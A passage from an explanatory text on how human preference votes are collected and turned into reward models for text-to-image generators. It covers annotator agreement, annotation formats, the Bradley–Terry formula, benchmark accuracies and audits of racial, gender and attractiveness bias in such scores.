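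These users knew what they had in mind, unlike the outside annotators who scored 68.0 per cent at predicting their choices. But nobody else can check their judgements. If a stranger would have picked the other mug, the user may have voted carelessly or wanted a square handle without saying so. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) calls the origin of these choices both the dataset's main strength and its main caveat. It describes HPDv2, in which hired annotators ranked several generators' images for the same prompt, as less noisy but not free of bias.

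Kirstain and colleagues therefore screened users by their behaviour. They required users to log in with a Google or Discord account, banned people who judged unreasonably fast or ran several copies of the app at once, and capped each user at 1,000 interactions, raising the cap from time to time. They concede that some careless votes probably remain.

Filtering by agreement, as Xu and colleagues did, catches careless people who click at a normal speed. It also screens out attentive people with unusual taste, because a hiring test cannot distinguish them from careless ones. Xu and colleagues were more selective still when they tested ImageReward, taking the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers. ImageReward's 65.1 per cent accuracy therefore shows how well it predicts the judgements of a fairly select group.

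Most of the disagreement between annotators must have causes other than carelessness. If careful annotators always agreed with each other and the rest clicked at random, about 45 per cent of all votes would have to be random to bring agreement down to 65.3 per cent. That is hard to believe of people who had passed a test and whose work inspectors checked.

### Noise and taste

The agreement figure can't identify those causes, as a simple calculation shows. If every pair contained a better image and each annotator independently picked it 78 per cent of the time, two annotators would both be right for 61 per cent of pairs and both wrong for 5 per cent. They would therefore agree 66 per cent of the time, close to what Xu and colleagues found. All disagreement would then be noise, and using more raters would reduce its effect. A majority of three would pick the better image 88 per cent of the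 time, and a majority of five 93 per cent.

Now suppose nobody makes mistakes but tastes differ, so that 78 per cent of people always prefer the café scene and 22 per cent always prefer the plain grey picture. Two people picked at random still agree 66 per cent of the time. Adding raters makes the estimate of the split more precise without changing the split itself. A majority vote of a thousand people would almost certainly choose the café scene, and 22 per cent of users would still get a picture they like less.

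Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking the same people again later. In the first case, a person would repeat her earlier choice only 66 per cent of the time, and in the second she always would. Real data surely contain both kinds of disagreement, but the agreement figures from Xu and colleagues compare different people, so we can't use them to work out how much there is of each kind.

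Annotators sometimes disagree even when taste can hardly be the reason, as when they judge whether a street has no cars in it. In *NegT2IBench*, they were unanimous on 88.3 per cent of affirmative statements but only 70.2 per cent of negated ones. Roy and colleagues, whose image pairs each had one correct answer, found that kappa between pairs of annotators ran from 0.405 to 0.874, with an average of 0.681. When a question has a right answer, low agreement points to slips, or to unclear images or wording. A majority vote is a sensible remedy for slips at least.

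The usual ways of combining votes treat all disagreement as noise, whether or not it is. For *EvalMuse-40K* (2024), Han, Fan and colleagues had three people rate each image from 1 to 5 for prompt fit, and added raters, up to six in total, when the scores differed by two points or more. They used the average score as the final label. This works well if one of the three misread the prompt. But if three people give a 1 and three give a 5, the label is 3, which none of them chose.

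Voting rules can also hide a split. In *TIT-Score* (2025), which tests how well generators follow long prompts, 15 trained annotators chose between images or called a tie. Where there was no strong consensus, an image could still win if at least eight people expressed a preference and 75 per cent of those chose it. An image could therefore be labelled "preferred" with six votes, against two for the other image and seven ties. A preference model trained only on the final label would receive no information about this split.

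### Matching the question to the fault

Some disagreement between annotators comes from the question they are asked, rather than from their attention or taste. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*. They had the same six professional annotators, all with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning, use every annotation format. They generated images from 30 prompts per skill with three open models, FLUX.1 [dev], FLUX.2 [dev] and Z-Image-Turbo.

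The first test concerned visual artifacts, such as malformed hands. Annotators rated each image from 1 to 5 and painted over whatever looked wrong. The researchers then calculated the fraction of the image's pixels that each painted mask covered.

The study compared three ways of judging lettering: a yes-or-no question, a rating, and a word-by-word check in which annotators also marked the gaps where extra text appeared. The word-by-word score is the number of correct words minus the number of faulty gaps, divided by the number of words expected. If a sign should read "OPEN 24 HOURS" but reads "OPEN OPEN 24 HOURS", all three words are correct but one gap is faulty, so it scores 2/3.

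The last test covered landmarks, artistic styles and named things such as products and characters. Annotators first answered yes-or-no questions from memory, with "unsure" as an option. Then a program showed them three reference pictures of the landmark or style beside the generated image.

| Skill | Format | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 1–5 rating | 0.39 | 0.27–0.50 |
| Artifacts | Region marking | 0.82 | 0.56–0.89 |
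| Lettering | Yes-or-no question | 0.63 | 0.47–0.75 |
| Lettering | Rating | 0.81 | 0.71–0.86 |
| Lettering | Word by word | 0.89 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes-or-no question | 0.47 | 0.25–0.68 |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Yes-or-no with references | 0.57 | 0.47–0.66 |
| Landmarks, styles, names | Rating with references | 0.64 | 0.54–0.72 |

The reference pictures most clearly reduced the "unsure" answers, which fell from 63 per cent to 2.5 per cent. Most of these annotators' doubts evidently came from not knowing what the landmark or style looked like, and adding raters who were equally unfamiliar with it would not have helped. The better formats also needed fewer annotators. Agreement on region marking stabilised with about four, whereas agreement on artifact ratings still depended heavily on which annotators the researchers included.

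Eldesokey and colleagues also report an "extreme disagreement rate", the share of images for which the highest and lowest scores differ by at least 40 per cent of the scale. For artifacts, the rate fell from 62.2 per cent with ratings to 0 with region marking, but this result is less impressive than it looks because the threshold is harder to reach with region marking. On a scale from 1 to 5, the threshold is a gap of two points, which one dissenter among six people can produce. With region marking, the areas that two annotators mark must differ by at least 40 per cent of the whole image. A malformed hand might cover 3 per cent of a picture. If one person marks the hand and another sees nothing wrong, they disagree completely about whether there is a fault, but their scores differ by only 0.03.

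The marked areas do seem to have been tiny. In a later evaluation of four generators, which used other prompts, the artifact scores ranged from 0.995 to 0.998 out of 1, which implies annotators marked about 0.2 to 0.5 per cent of the average image. The artifact test used prompts chosen to provoke faults, so its marked areas may have been larger, but a rate of 0 could still be due almost entirely to the scale. The measure is skewed the other way for yes-or-no questions, because any disagreement between annotators counts as extreme.

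Alpha doesn't have this defect, because it compares the gaps with the overall spread of the scores. The rise from 0.39 to 0.82 is substantial, but it may depend on a few images with large, obvious faults. When most scores are close to zero, those few images account for most of the spread, which might explain why the interval for region marking is so wide. The painted area also measures a fault's size rather than its importance, and a serious fault such as a sixth finger covers very little of the image.

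The sample was also small. Eldesokey and colleagues started with 20 prompts per skill and increased this to 30 because the estimates had not settled. They say that 30 prompts clearly separated the competing formats, which is true for artifacts and for yes-or-no versus word-by-word checks of lettering. But the intervals for the formats with reference pictures overlap with the interval for answering from memory. All six annotators were also experts in the field, who may be better than most people at spotting a generator's typical mistakes.

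Eldesokey and colleagues also kept the ordinary rating for overall aesthetic quality and tested no alternative. Breaking a judgement into small factual parts works when it has such parts, as with lettering, but it is much less obvious how to break up the question of whether the café scene is nicer than the grey one.

### What a choice leaves out

Even a careful, unanimous choice can be poor training material, for instance when both images are bad. Xu and colleagues' annotators flagged body problems, such as distorted limbs, in about 21 per cent of images. If two pictures of a violinist both have mangled hands, the annotator still has to rank them, and one of them becomes the preferred example. A tie option only partly helps, since people can choose it both for two excellent pictures and for two hopeless ones.

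Automatic labelling has the same weakness. *OSPO* (2025), which trains generators on their own images, examined 16,000 pairs produced by one such model. In every category of prompt, some pairs had two images that followed the prompt about equally well or equally badly, but the labelling procedure still marked one as better.

Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a real photograph as the preferred image. They started with 25,096 professional photographs and dropped the less colourful ones. A program then found the main subject of each remaining photograph, and an old version of Stable Diffusion repainted that part, usually making it worse. The researchers discarded pairs whose two images had similar PickScore ratings, and kept the 512 pairs whose photographs were rated highest. Nobody compared the images by hand, but the data still depended on human choices, because PickScore was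 trained on them and photography sites had selected the original pictures.

Training had two stages. In the first, the generator learned to produce images more like the photographs, and in the second it learned from the pairs. Chen and colleagues compared the result with Diffusion-DPO, a method that trains a generator directly on preference pairs, using 851,000 human-labelled pairs from Pick-a-Pic. These are some of their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, scored by PickScore and by a newer preference model, HPSv3:

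| Training | PickScore | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.65 | 5.98 |
| 851,000 human-labelled pairs | 21.03 | 6.80 |
| Photographs, first stage only | 20.87 | 6.83 |
| 512 photograph pairs, second stage only | 20.74 | 6.11 |
| Photographs, both stages | 21.04 | 7.33 |
| Popular AI images, both stages | 21.57 | 8.67 |

Although 512 pairs matched 851,000, the comparison changes the training method as well as the data. The pairs did little on their own, and much of the gain came from the first stage, which was not used with the human-labelled data. The last row complicates the case for real photographs, because scores rose further when Chen and colleagues applied the same procedure to popular images from Civitai, a site for sharing AI art. It is unclear from the scores whether the images don't need to be real as long as people like them, or whether preference models, which learned largely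 from choices between generated images, favour a generated look.

Chen and colleagues also asked 18 people to compare images from a larger model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, on 60 prompts. The majority preferred the version trained on photographs. It beat the untrained model on 11 of 15 anime prompts, although one might expect photographs to help little with anime. It beat Diffusion-DPO on 9 of those 15, which is close to an even split. Chen and colleagues say that their method does not replace human judgement.

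A choice can also be hard to learn from when the two images differ in many ways. The café scene and the plain picture differ in background, lighting, steam, glaze and handle, so a vote for the café scene doesn't show which of these mattered. A model trained on many such votes has to infer this from what the winning images have in common, and it may learn to associate steam with winning.

Bansal, Srivastava and Karande (2026), in *Seeing Through Preferences*, borrow an idea from psychology to deal with this. People compare two things by lining up what they share, and then notice the differences between matching parts. Two pictures of nearly the same mug draw attention to the handle, while a mug and a landscape offer nothing to line up. Their method, PrefLens, therefore builds close variants of an image that somebody has already chosen:

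1. Take the preferred image from a human-labelled pair. Bansal and colleagues had 7,459 such pairs.
2. Make 100 altered copies, each with 3 to 11 random changes such as noise, blur, colour shifts, warping or the removal of a region.
3. Score every copy with ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor, so that it becomes a point on a two-dimensional map.
4. Discard copies that land too close to the original, since the difference may be too small to matter.
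5. Group the rest into clusters, and pick copies from each cluster that lie far apart.

Each selected copy then serves as the rejected image in a new pair. Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained with Diffusion-DPO on the selected copies beat its untrained version 69.2 per cent of the time, averaged over five automated scores. Training on all the copies gave a win rate of 61.4 per cent, and training on the original human pairs gave 50.1 per cent, which is no improvement. The images in a pair can also be too similar. Copies made with AugMix, a standard technique for small image alterations, often looked almost the same as the original, and training on them gave a win rate of 48.2 per cent, and only 20.0 per cent on the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

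Human evaluation matters because two of the five scores had also helped to select the copies. Three annotators ranked images from the untrained generator, a version trained on the original pairs and a version trained on the PrefLens pairs. They ranked the PrefLens version's images first in 49 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the generator and the set of prompts. A third would mean no preference. Their rankings agreed well (Kendall's tau of 0.71, where 1 means identical order).

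PrefLens gets its extra pairs by assuming that an altered copy is worse than the original. That is usually safe for blur or a missing region, and Bansal and colleagues had people check 500 of the pairs. But a generator mostly learns from the new pairs to avoid damage, and learns little about what people find attractive. The method also depends on the original choice being good. If the shop owner picked a mug with a round handle because the alternative was even further from hers, PrefLens would build all its comparisons from an image with the wrong handle.

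## How is a preference model built from human choices?

Most preference models turn people's choices into scores with the same formula, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The models differ mainly in whose choices they learn from and in the network that processes the image.

### From choices to scores

Bradley and Terry's model gives every option a positive strength $w$ and assumes that the odds of choosing A over B equal the ratio of their strengths. If A is twice as strong as B, people choose A two times out of three. A neural network can more easily produce a score $s$ that may be negative, so preference models set $w=e^{s}$. The chance that someone chooses A is then

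$$P(A)=\frac{w_A}{w_A+w_B}=\frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A}+e^{s_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

The last expression is the logistic function of the difference in scores. It is 0.5 when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score increases relative to the other.

Suppose a network gives the café scene a score of 1.2 and the plain grey picture 0.4. The difference of 0.8 means the predicted chance that a person picks the café scene is 69 per cent. Training compares this prediction with the actual vote by calculating a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the chosen image. If the person picked the café scene, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the person picked the grey picture, it is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. The push on the score gap is proportional to the probability given to the rejected image, so a vote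 for the grey picture narrows the gap more than twice as strongly as a vote for the café scene widens it.

When many people vote on the same pair of images, the loss is lowest where the predicted chance of choosing an image matches its share of the votes. If 78 out of 100 people choose the café scene, this happens when its score is 1.27 higher than the other image's, which gives a predicted chance of 78 per cent. If all 100 choose it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and never reaches a minimum.

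The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both doesn't change the result. The two images in a pair also share a prompt, so the loss never compares images made from different prompts. An image that scores 1.2 for one prompt may therefore not be better than an image that scores 0.9 for another.

Elo ratings, which come from chess and which many leaderboards of AI models have adopted, use the same formula on another scale:

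$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Multiplying a Bradley–Terry score by 400/ln 10, or about 174, gives an Elo rating. The gap of 0.8 becomes 139 points, and the predicted chance is still 69 per cent. The change in chess ratings after a game also matches a training step. The winner gains a fixed number, say 32, times the loser's predicted chance of winning. The favourite here would gain 10 points by winning and lose 22 by losing.

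A leaderboard stores one rating per generator, and a new generator has no rating until people vote on its images. A preference model instead calculates a score from the image and the prompt. The same votes can be used for both. For example, *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* describes a Bradley–Terry preference model trained on about five million votes from Arena, a public leaderboard.

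### The first generation

For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues started from BLIP, a network already trained on captioned images. CLIP compares its image and text embeddings only at the end, whereas ImageReward combines BLIP's image and text features through cross-attention, which helps it connect "blue" with the mug and not with the sky. A small network on top, the scoring head, turns the result into one number. The model overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues froze some of BLIP's layers. In their tests with about 8,000 training prompts, accuracy was 65.1 per cent with BLIP and 63.0 per cent with CLIP. With only 1,000 prompts, BLIP reached 63.1 per cent.

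PickScore has a simpler design but was trained on more data. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP-H on 583,747 judgements from their web app, and the score is still the match between the prompt and image embeddings, multiplied by a constant. Their main change was to learn from ties. A vote for image A sets the target probabilities to 1 for A and 0 for B, while a tie sets both to 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. They also gave less weight to judgements on common prompts so that a few of them wouldn't dominate the training. PickScore often chose a more attractive image than CLIP-H did, though sometimes that image fitted the prompt less well.

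Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, also used CLIP but trained it on new data. Earlier collections consisted mostly of images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so it was unclear whether models trained on them worked for other generators. Wu and colleagues collected 798,090 choices among images from nine generators and real photographs. They also found that users' prompts were full of style words, many of them contradictory, and that about 15 per cent of the prompts in a popular collection named the illustrator Greg Rutkowski. They therefore had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts as plain sentences. They trained the resulting model, HPSv2, on images from four of the generators and the photographs, and its test included images from five generators not used in training.

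### Larger networks and cleaner votes

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, and introduced a new dataset, HPDv3, with 1.17 million comparisons. The dataset covers newer generators such as FLUX.1 [dev] and includes professional-quality photographs as examples of very good images. Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, except for pairs that came from users' own choices on Midjourney. For training, Ma and colleagues kept only annotated pairs with a confidence level above 95 per cent.

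HPSv3 also changes the formula. It predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each score, and training averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the possible scores. If the café scene and the grey picture have means of 1.2 and 0.4 and standard deviations of 1.5 each, the predicted chance that the café scene is preferred drops from 69 per cent to about 62. The model can therefore allow for a hard or badly labelled pair without moving the two means closer together.

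Their ablation, in which they changed one part at a time, suggests that the larger network mattered most. These are accuracies on HPDv3's test pairs:

| Network | Loss | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | Not stated | 63.5 |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | With uncertainty | 66.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | Ordinary | 76.3 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | With uncertainty | 76.9 |

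CLIP trained on the new data did no better than HPSv2, which scored 65.3 without that data. So the new data did not help a small network, at least with these training settings. Allowing for uncertainty added only 0.6 points here, but 2.2 on PickScore's test set.

*Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces LLaVA-Reward, which is built on a vision-language model with 4.2 billion parameters. A scoring head computes a score directly from the model's internal state, without generating text. Small interchangeable add-ons adapt the model to score images for prompt fit, visual faults or safety.

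Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *VisionReward*, split the judgement into 61 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the details are refined. Annotators answered about three million such questions on 48,000 images, with 89.3 per cent consistency, and a vision-language model learned to give the same answers. The score is a weighted sum:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{61} w_i\,[\text{answer } i \text{ is yes}]$$

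VisionReward's weights are fitted to 44,000 human choices by logistic regression, which here is the Bradley–Terry model with a very simple score. If two images differ only on a question with a weight of 0.8, the one with the answer "yes" has a 69 per cent chance of being preferred. The method is attractive because anyone can look up why an image scored well. VisionReward's accuracy was 81.7 per cent on HPDv2's test set, slightly below HPSv2's 83.3. On 500 new pairs, its accuracy was 59.5 per cent and PickScore's was 57.6, a gap smaller than the sampling error.

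Some recent scorers generate their own questions. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model, TRM, that lists requirements for each image, answers yes or no to each requirement, and then gives a score. They trained it first on about 48,000 examples of image generation and editing, annotated by an AI model and corrected by experts, and then on about 4,000 preference pairs. They initially used a Bradley–Terry-style objective as the reward, but TRM's scores drifted to the ends of the scale because a wider gap between two scores always earned more reward, even when the order was already right. They solved this by letting the reward for the right order grow only until the gap reached a small fixed margin.

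DiT-Reward takes its features from an image generator. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DiT-Reward*, reasoned that a network able to draw a convincing mug must already contain information about what makes one convincing. They used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. Scoring goes as follows:

1. Compress the image into a latent.
2. Mix in 0.5 per cent noise, since the generator learned to process noisy latents rather than clean ones.
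3. Run the latent and the prompt through the generator's 38 layers.
4. Take the internal values of four layers, average each over the whole image, and join them into one list.
5. Have a small scoring head turn the list into a number.

Yang and colleagues trained DiT-Reward with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss on the same mixture of data as HPSv3, which allows a fairly clean comparison of the two networks. With the generator frozen and only the scoring head trained, accuracy on HPDv3 was 72.3 per cent, so the generator already contained much of the useful information before it was trained on any votes. Training the generator as well raised accuracy to 77.6 per cent. DiT-Reward can also score a latent without turning it into an image. This took 54 milliseconds per image, against 89 for HPSv3, but it only works if the generator being fine-tuned with the reward uses the same kind of latent.

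### How accurate are the models?

Ma and colleagues and Yang and colleagues report the share of human choices that each model predicted on four test sets:

| Model | HPDv3 (%) | HPDv2 (%) | PickScore test (%) | ImageReward test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-H | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
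| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 or 65.1 | 66.8 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |

Ma and colleagues reported a score of 72.8 for HPSv3 on the PickScore test, but Yang and colleagues got 65.1 when they ran the released model with PickScore's official procedure. If the lower figure is used, PickScore is still the best predictor of choices made in its own app. DiT-Reward has a small lead over HPSv3, between 0.2 and 1.6 points.

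The columns differ so much because the tests differ in difficulty. The aesthetic predictor, which ignores the prompt, scored 76.8 per cent on HPDv2 but only 57.4 per cent on ImageReward's test. HPDv2 includes many pairs in which one image is clearly better, and these are easy for both people and models. Wu and colleagues found that annotators agreed 93.1 per cent of the time when one image came from GLIDE, an early generator, and the other from Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65.2 per cent of the time when the images came from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

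ImageReward matched human choices 65.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as two trained annotators agreed with each other (65.3 per cent). A model can score higher than the rate at which annotators agree. In the earlier example, annotators each pick the better image 78 per cent of the time and so agree on only 66 per cent of pairs, but a predictor that always picked the better image would match 78 per cent of a single person's votes. On that assumption, ImageReward was a little over halfway from guessing to perfect prediction. The true ceiling was probably higher, since Xu and colleagues took the test prompts from annotators who agreed more with the researchers.

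Many newer benchmarks avoid this problem by keeping only pairs on which people agree. *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, or MMRB2, has 1,000 text-to-image pairs, made with recent generators, on which experts strongly agree. *RubricRM* (2026) keeps only the pairs from an older benchmark, GenAI-Bench, on which three experts all agree with the original label. A perfect model should score close to 100 per cent on such pairs, so a model's errors are harder to attribute to disagreement among people. However, these benchmarks leave out the close calls that make up much of fine-tuning, where the competing images usually come from one generator.

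Bai and colleagues published one of the newest comparisons in October 2026:

| Scorer | MMRB2 (%) | GenAI-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | 70.8 |
| RationalRewards | 64.2 | 69.8 |
| TRM | 67.9 | 71.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 73.1 |

HPSv3 was only about ten points better than guessing on MMRB2, although its raters strongly agreed. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a general model not built for scoring pictures, did best on both tests. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 1.5 points, so TRM's lead over GPT-4.1 on MMRB2 could be chance. *RationalRewards* (2026) introduces a scorer that reasons in writing and reports that it beats every open single-score model by a wide margin on both benchmarks. In Bai and colleagues' table, the scorer beats HPSv3 on MMRB2 but falls slightly behind it on GenAI-Bench.

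The treatment of ties can also reverse a ranking. Bai and colleagues left out pairs in which a scorer gave both images the same score. In a test of prompt fit reported by Zhou and colleagues, HPS-v2.1, an update of HPSv2, got 70.1 per cent without ties but 47.3 per cent with them, while LLaVA-Reward got about 66 per cent either way.

### Detailed images

Older preference models may undervalue detailed images. In *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (ICCV 2025), Ba, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to add detail to short prompts, then gave the enriched prompts to several image generators. CLIP, PickScore, BLIP and ImageReward tended to score the richer images lower than plain ones when judging them against the original short prompts.

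Their explanation starts from how CLIP compares an image $v$ with a text $t$. They approximate its score as

$$\frac{I(v;t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,I(v)}}$$

where $I(t)$ and $I(v)$ are the amounts of information in the text and the image, and $I(v;t)$ is the amount they share. Suppose the prompt contains 4 units. An image that shows exactly those 4 units scores 4/√(4 × 4), or 1. An image that shows them along with 12 more units of texture, light and atmosphere scores 4/√(4 × 16), or 0.5. The formula is an analogy more than a description of what CLIP calculates, but it does suggest why a network trained to match pictures with captions might penalise whatever the caption leaves out.

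The evidence of a bias against detail is weaker for preference models than for CLIP. Ba and colleagues took 360,000 prompts from an updated version of Pick-a-Pic, each with a rejected and a preferred image, and added a new image made from an enriched version of the prompt. They trained their own scorer on these sets of three and compared it with other models on separate test sets. They assumed the new image was the best and did not ask people to vote on it. CLIP scored the new image above the preferred one 52.8 per cent of the time, ImageReward 58.0 per cent and PickScore 75.4 per cent. PickScore's result does not suggest a bias against detail. The new images also came from much better generators, so higher scores for them may have had little to do with detail.

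Ba and colleagues' scorer put the new image first every time, but this may only mean that it had learned to recognise images from the newer generators. On the comparison that people had voted on, it scored 66.4 per cent and PickScore scored 74.8. More detail isn't always better. If the prompt is "a blue mug on a plain background", the shop owner wants the model to mark down the steam, the oak table and the rainy window.

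### Ageing

A preference model learns from images made by the generators available when people voted, and newer generators make different images with different faults. PickScore's accuracy was 14.2 points lower on HPDv3 than on HPDv2, which has older images. But the accuracy of the aesthetic predictor, which was trained on neither dataset, was 16.9 points lower, so HPDv3 may just be harder. HPSv3's 60.2 per cent accuracy on MMRB2 is better evidence that preference models become less accurate as generators change, because experts clearly agreed on those pairs.

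*HPSv3++* (2026) tries to update HPSv3 with choices between images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator. HPSv3's scores varied less across six or so Qwen-Image pictures for one prompt than across pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with standard deviations of 2.79 and 3.53. After the model was trained on the new choices, the standard deviation for Qwen-Image roughly doubled to 5.63. A model that gives every candidate nearly the same score offers little guidance for fine-tuning, though a wider spread doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate ranking.

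The new test pairs compare two images from the same generator, as fine-tuning does. Annotators judged looks and prompt fit separately, since the two often conflict. The updated model predicted 79.1 per cent of the choices on looks and 88.1 per cent on prompt fit, compared with about 75 and 73 per cent for HPSv3.

These figures probably overstate how well both models perform. Before setting aside the test pairs, the researchers discarded every pair on which HPSv3 and a vision-language model both disagreed with the human choice. They describe this as removing obvious errors, but the filter discarded about a third of the prompt-fit pairs and 29 per cent of the pairs on looks. Some of those choices must have been genuine preferences, and all of them were pairs that HPSv3 had got wrong.

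The updated model also reached 86.7 per cent on HPDv3, ten points above HPSv3. Nearly all of that gain came from a second training stage, which used no new human choices. That stage added a component that estimates how capable the image's generator is. HPDv3 mostly pairs images from different generators, so the model may predict many of the winners just by recognising the better generator. Recognising the generator can't explain the higher accuracy on pairs where both images came from Qwen-Image, and it wouldn't help in fine-tuning a single generator.

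### Where the Bradley–Terry model fails

The formula assumes that the odds between two images don't depend on which other images are on offer. Suppose people are evenly split between the café scene and the grey picture, and someone adds a second café scene almost identical to the first. The model predicts that each image now gets a third of the votes. In reality, the two café scenes would probably get a quarter each and the grey picture would keep its half, so its odds against the first café scene would go from even to two to one.

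This distortion can arise only when people judge more than two images together, as they did for several datasets. Xu and colleagues derived their pairs from rankings of up to nine images. Ma and colleagues added Midjourney users' choices to HPDv3, and those users pick from four images. If three of the four are near-identical café scenes and the user picks one of those, splitting the choice into pairs produces two wins over near copies, which contain almost no information about taste.

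The formula also places all images for a prompt on one scale. If people choose A over B 69 per cent of the time, and B over C equally often, the formula implies that they choose A over C 83 per cent of the time. A group's choices can easily break this rule, even when each person is consistent. Suppose one customer ranks three mug pictures A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three pictures the same score, which predicts an even split for every pair.

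Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA-Reward that can represent such a cycle. It gives each image a pair of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow on a flat surface, and replaces the difference in scores with

$$a_1b_2-a_2b_1$$

where $(a_1,a_2)$ belongs to image A and $(b_1,b_2)$ to image B. Three arrows of length 1, spaced evenly around a circle, give a cycle in which each image beats the next 70 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues report that this version predicted choices better than the single score in their experiments. But it can only compare two images, and methods that fine-tune a generator on a reward usually need one number per image, so they also kept the single-score version.

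## Whose preferences does a single score represent?

A preference model trained on everybody's votes learns something like an average taste, which may not be the taste of anyone who voted. Suppose a generator can draw the shop owner's mug in vivid colours or in muted ones. Of the people who see the two pictures, 60 per cent choose the vivid one nine times in ten, and 40 per cent choose the muted one nine times in ten. The vivid picture's share of the votes is then

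$$0.6\times 0.9+0.4\times 0.1=0.58$$

In a Bradley–Terry model, a 58 per cent share of the votes puts the vivid picture 0.32 points ahead. Taken separately, the larger group's votes would put it 2.20 points ahead and the smaller group's 2.20 points behind. The pooled score therefore shows a weak preference for vivid colours that neither group holds.

A generator trained on this score can raise its reward by making every mug vivid, even if vivid mugs score only slightly higher. This will mostly please the larger group, but the smaller group will always get the picture it rejects nine times in ten.

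Two people picked at random agree about this pair only 51 per cent of the time, so a developer who keeps only the pairs that people agree on would discard it. HPSv3's developers used a filter of that kind. It surely removed careless votes, but Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) object in *Position* that it also removes exactly the disagreement in which unconventional tastes would appear. They add that nearly 89 per cent of HPSv3's annotators were between 18 and 40, and that annotators first had to match professional artists' judgements 80 per cent of the time.

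### Bias in scores for pictures of people

Pictures of people raise more serious problems than pictures of mugs, where the worst outcome is a colour somebody dislikes. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study by Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues from Princeton and Harvard, audited preference models and older metrics for racial and gender bias.

In the first half of the audit, the researchers tested what happens when a program raises an image's score. They left three fast generators unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise so that the image scored higher. As a control, they also used a reward for fine detail that involves no training data.

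One set of prompts named a person's race and gender and described them doing something ordinary, such as holding a phone. Optimising for PickScore increased the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual. The increase averaged 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men across the generators.

Another set mentioned neither race nor gender ("a photo of a doctor"). Here the researchers first searched for noise that produced, say, an Asian doctor, and then optimised from there. These are the shares of images of Asian, Black and Latino people that a classifier labelled White afterwards, averaged over the three groups:

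| Score being raised | Turned White (%) |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 89.2 |
| ImageReward | 76.1 |
| CLIP | 36.2 |
| PickScore | 21.0 |
| Aesthetic predictor | 19.9 |
| Fine detail (control) | 19.6 |

When the researchers lowered the HPSv2 score, only about 25 per cent turned White, so the direction of the change clearly mattered. PickScore was hardly worse than the control here, although it had the largest effect on sexual content. PickScore and HPSv2 both started from CLIP, so the difference presumably comes from the votes, the images people voted on or the training, which the audit doesn't separate. The audit's race labels are also approximate. The classifier compared each image's CLIP embedding with averages from photographs of people who had stated their race, and a change of lighting or style might shift the result.

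In the second half, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored sets of existing images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked White people highest on average and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". For prompts about jobs, scores tended to be higher for men in occupations where most US workers are men, and for women where most are women. This last pattern could arise even if the voters weren't prejudiced, because a network that has learned from captions what a nurse usually looks like will favour typical nurses, much as CLIPScore favoured typical animals over correct ones. The images also had unintended differences in earrings, facial hair and background.

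Some of the bias starts with the voters. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank faces presented as AI-generated, though half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, people tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked only about image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and scored the results with five preference models. In four of them, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score. The exception was ImageReward, whose annotators were instructed to judge prompt fit, fidelity and harmlessness. This is only one case, but it suggests that developers can reduce the bias by changing what they ask annotators to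 judge.

### A score for each community

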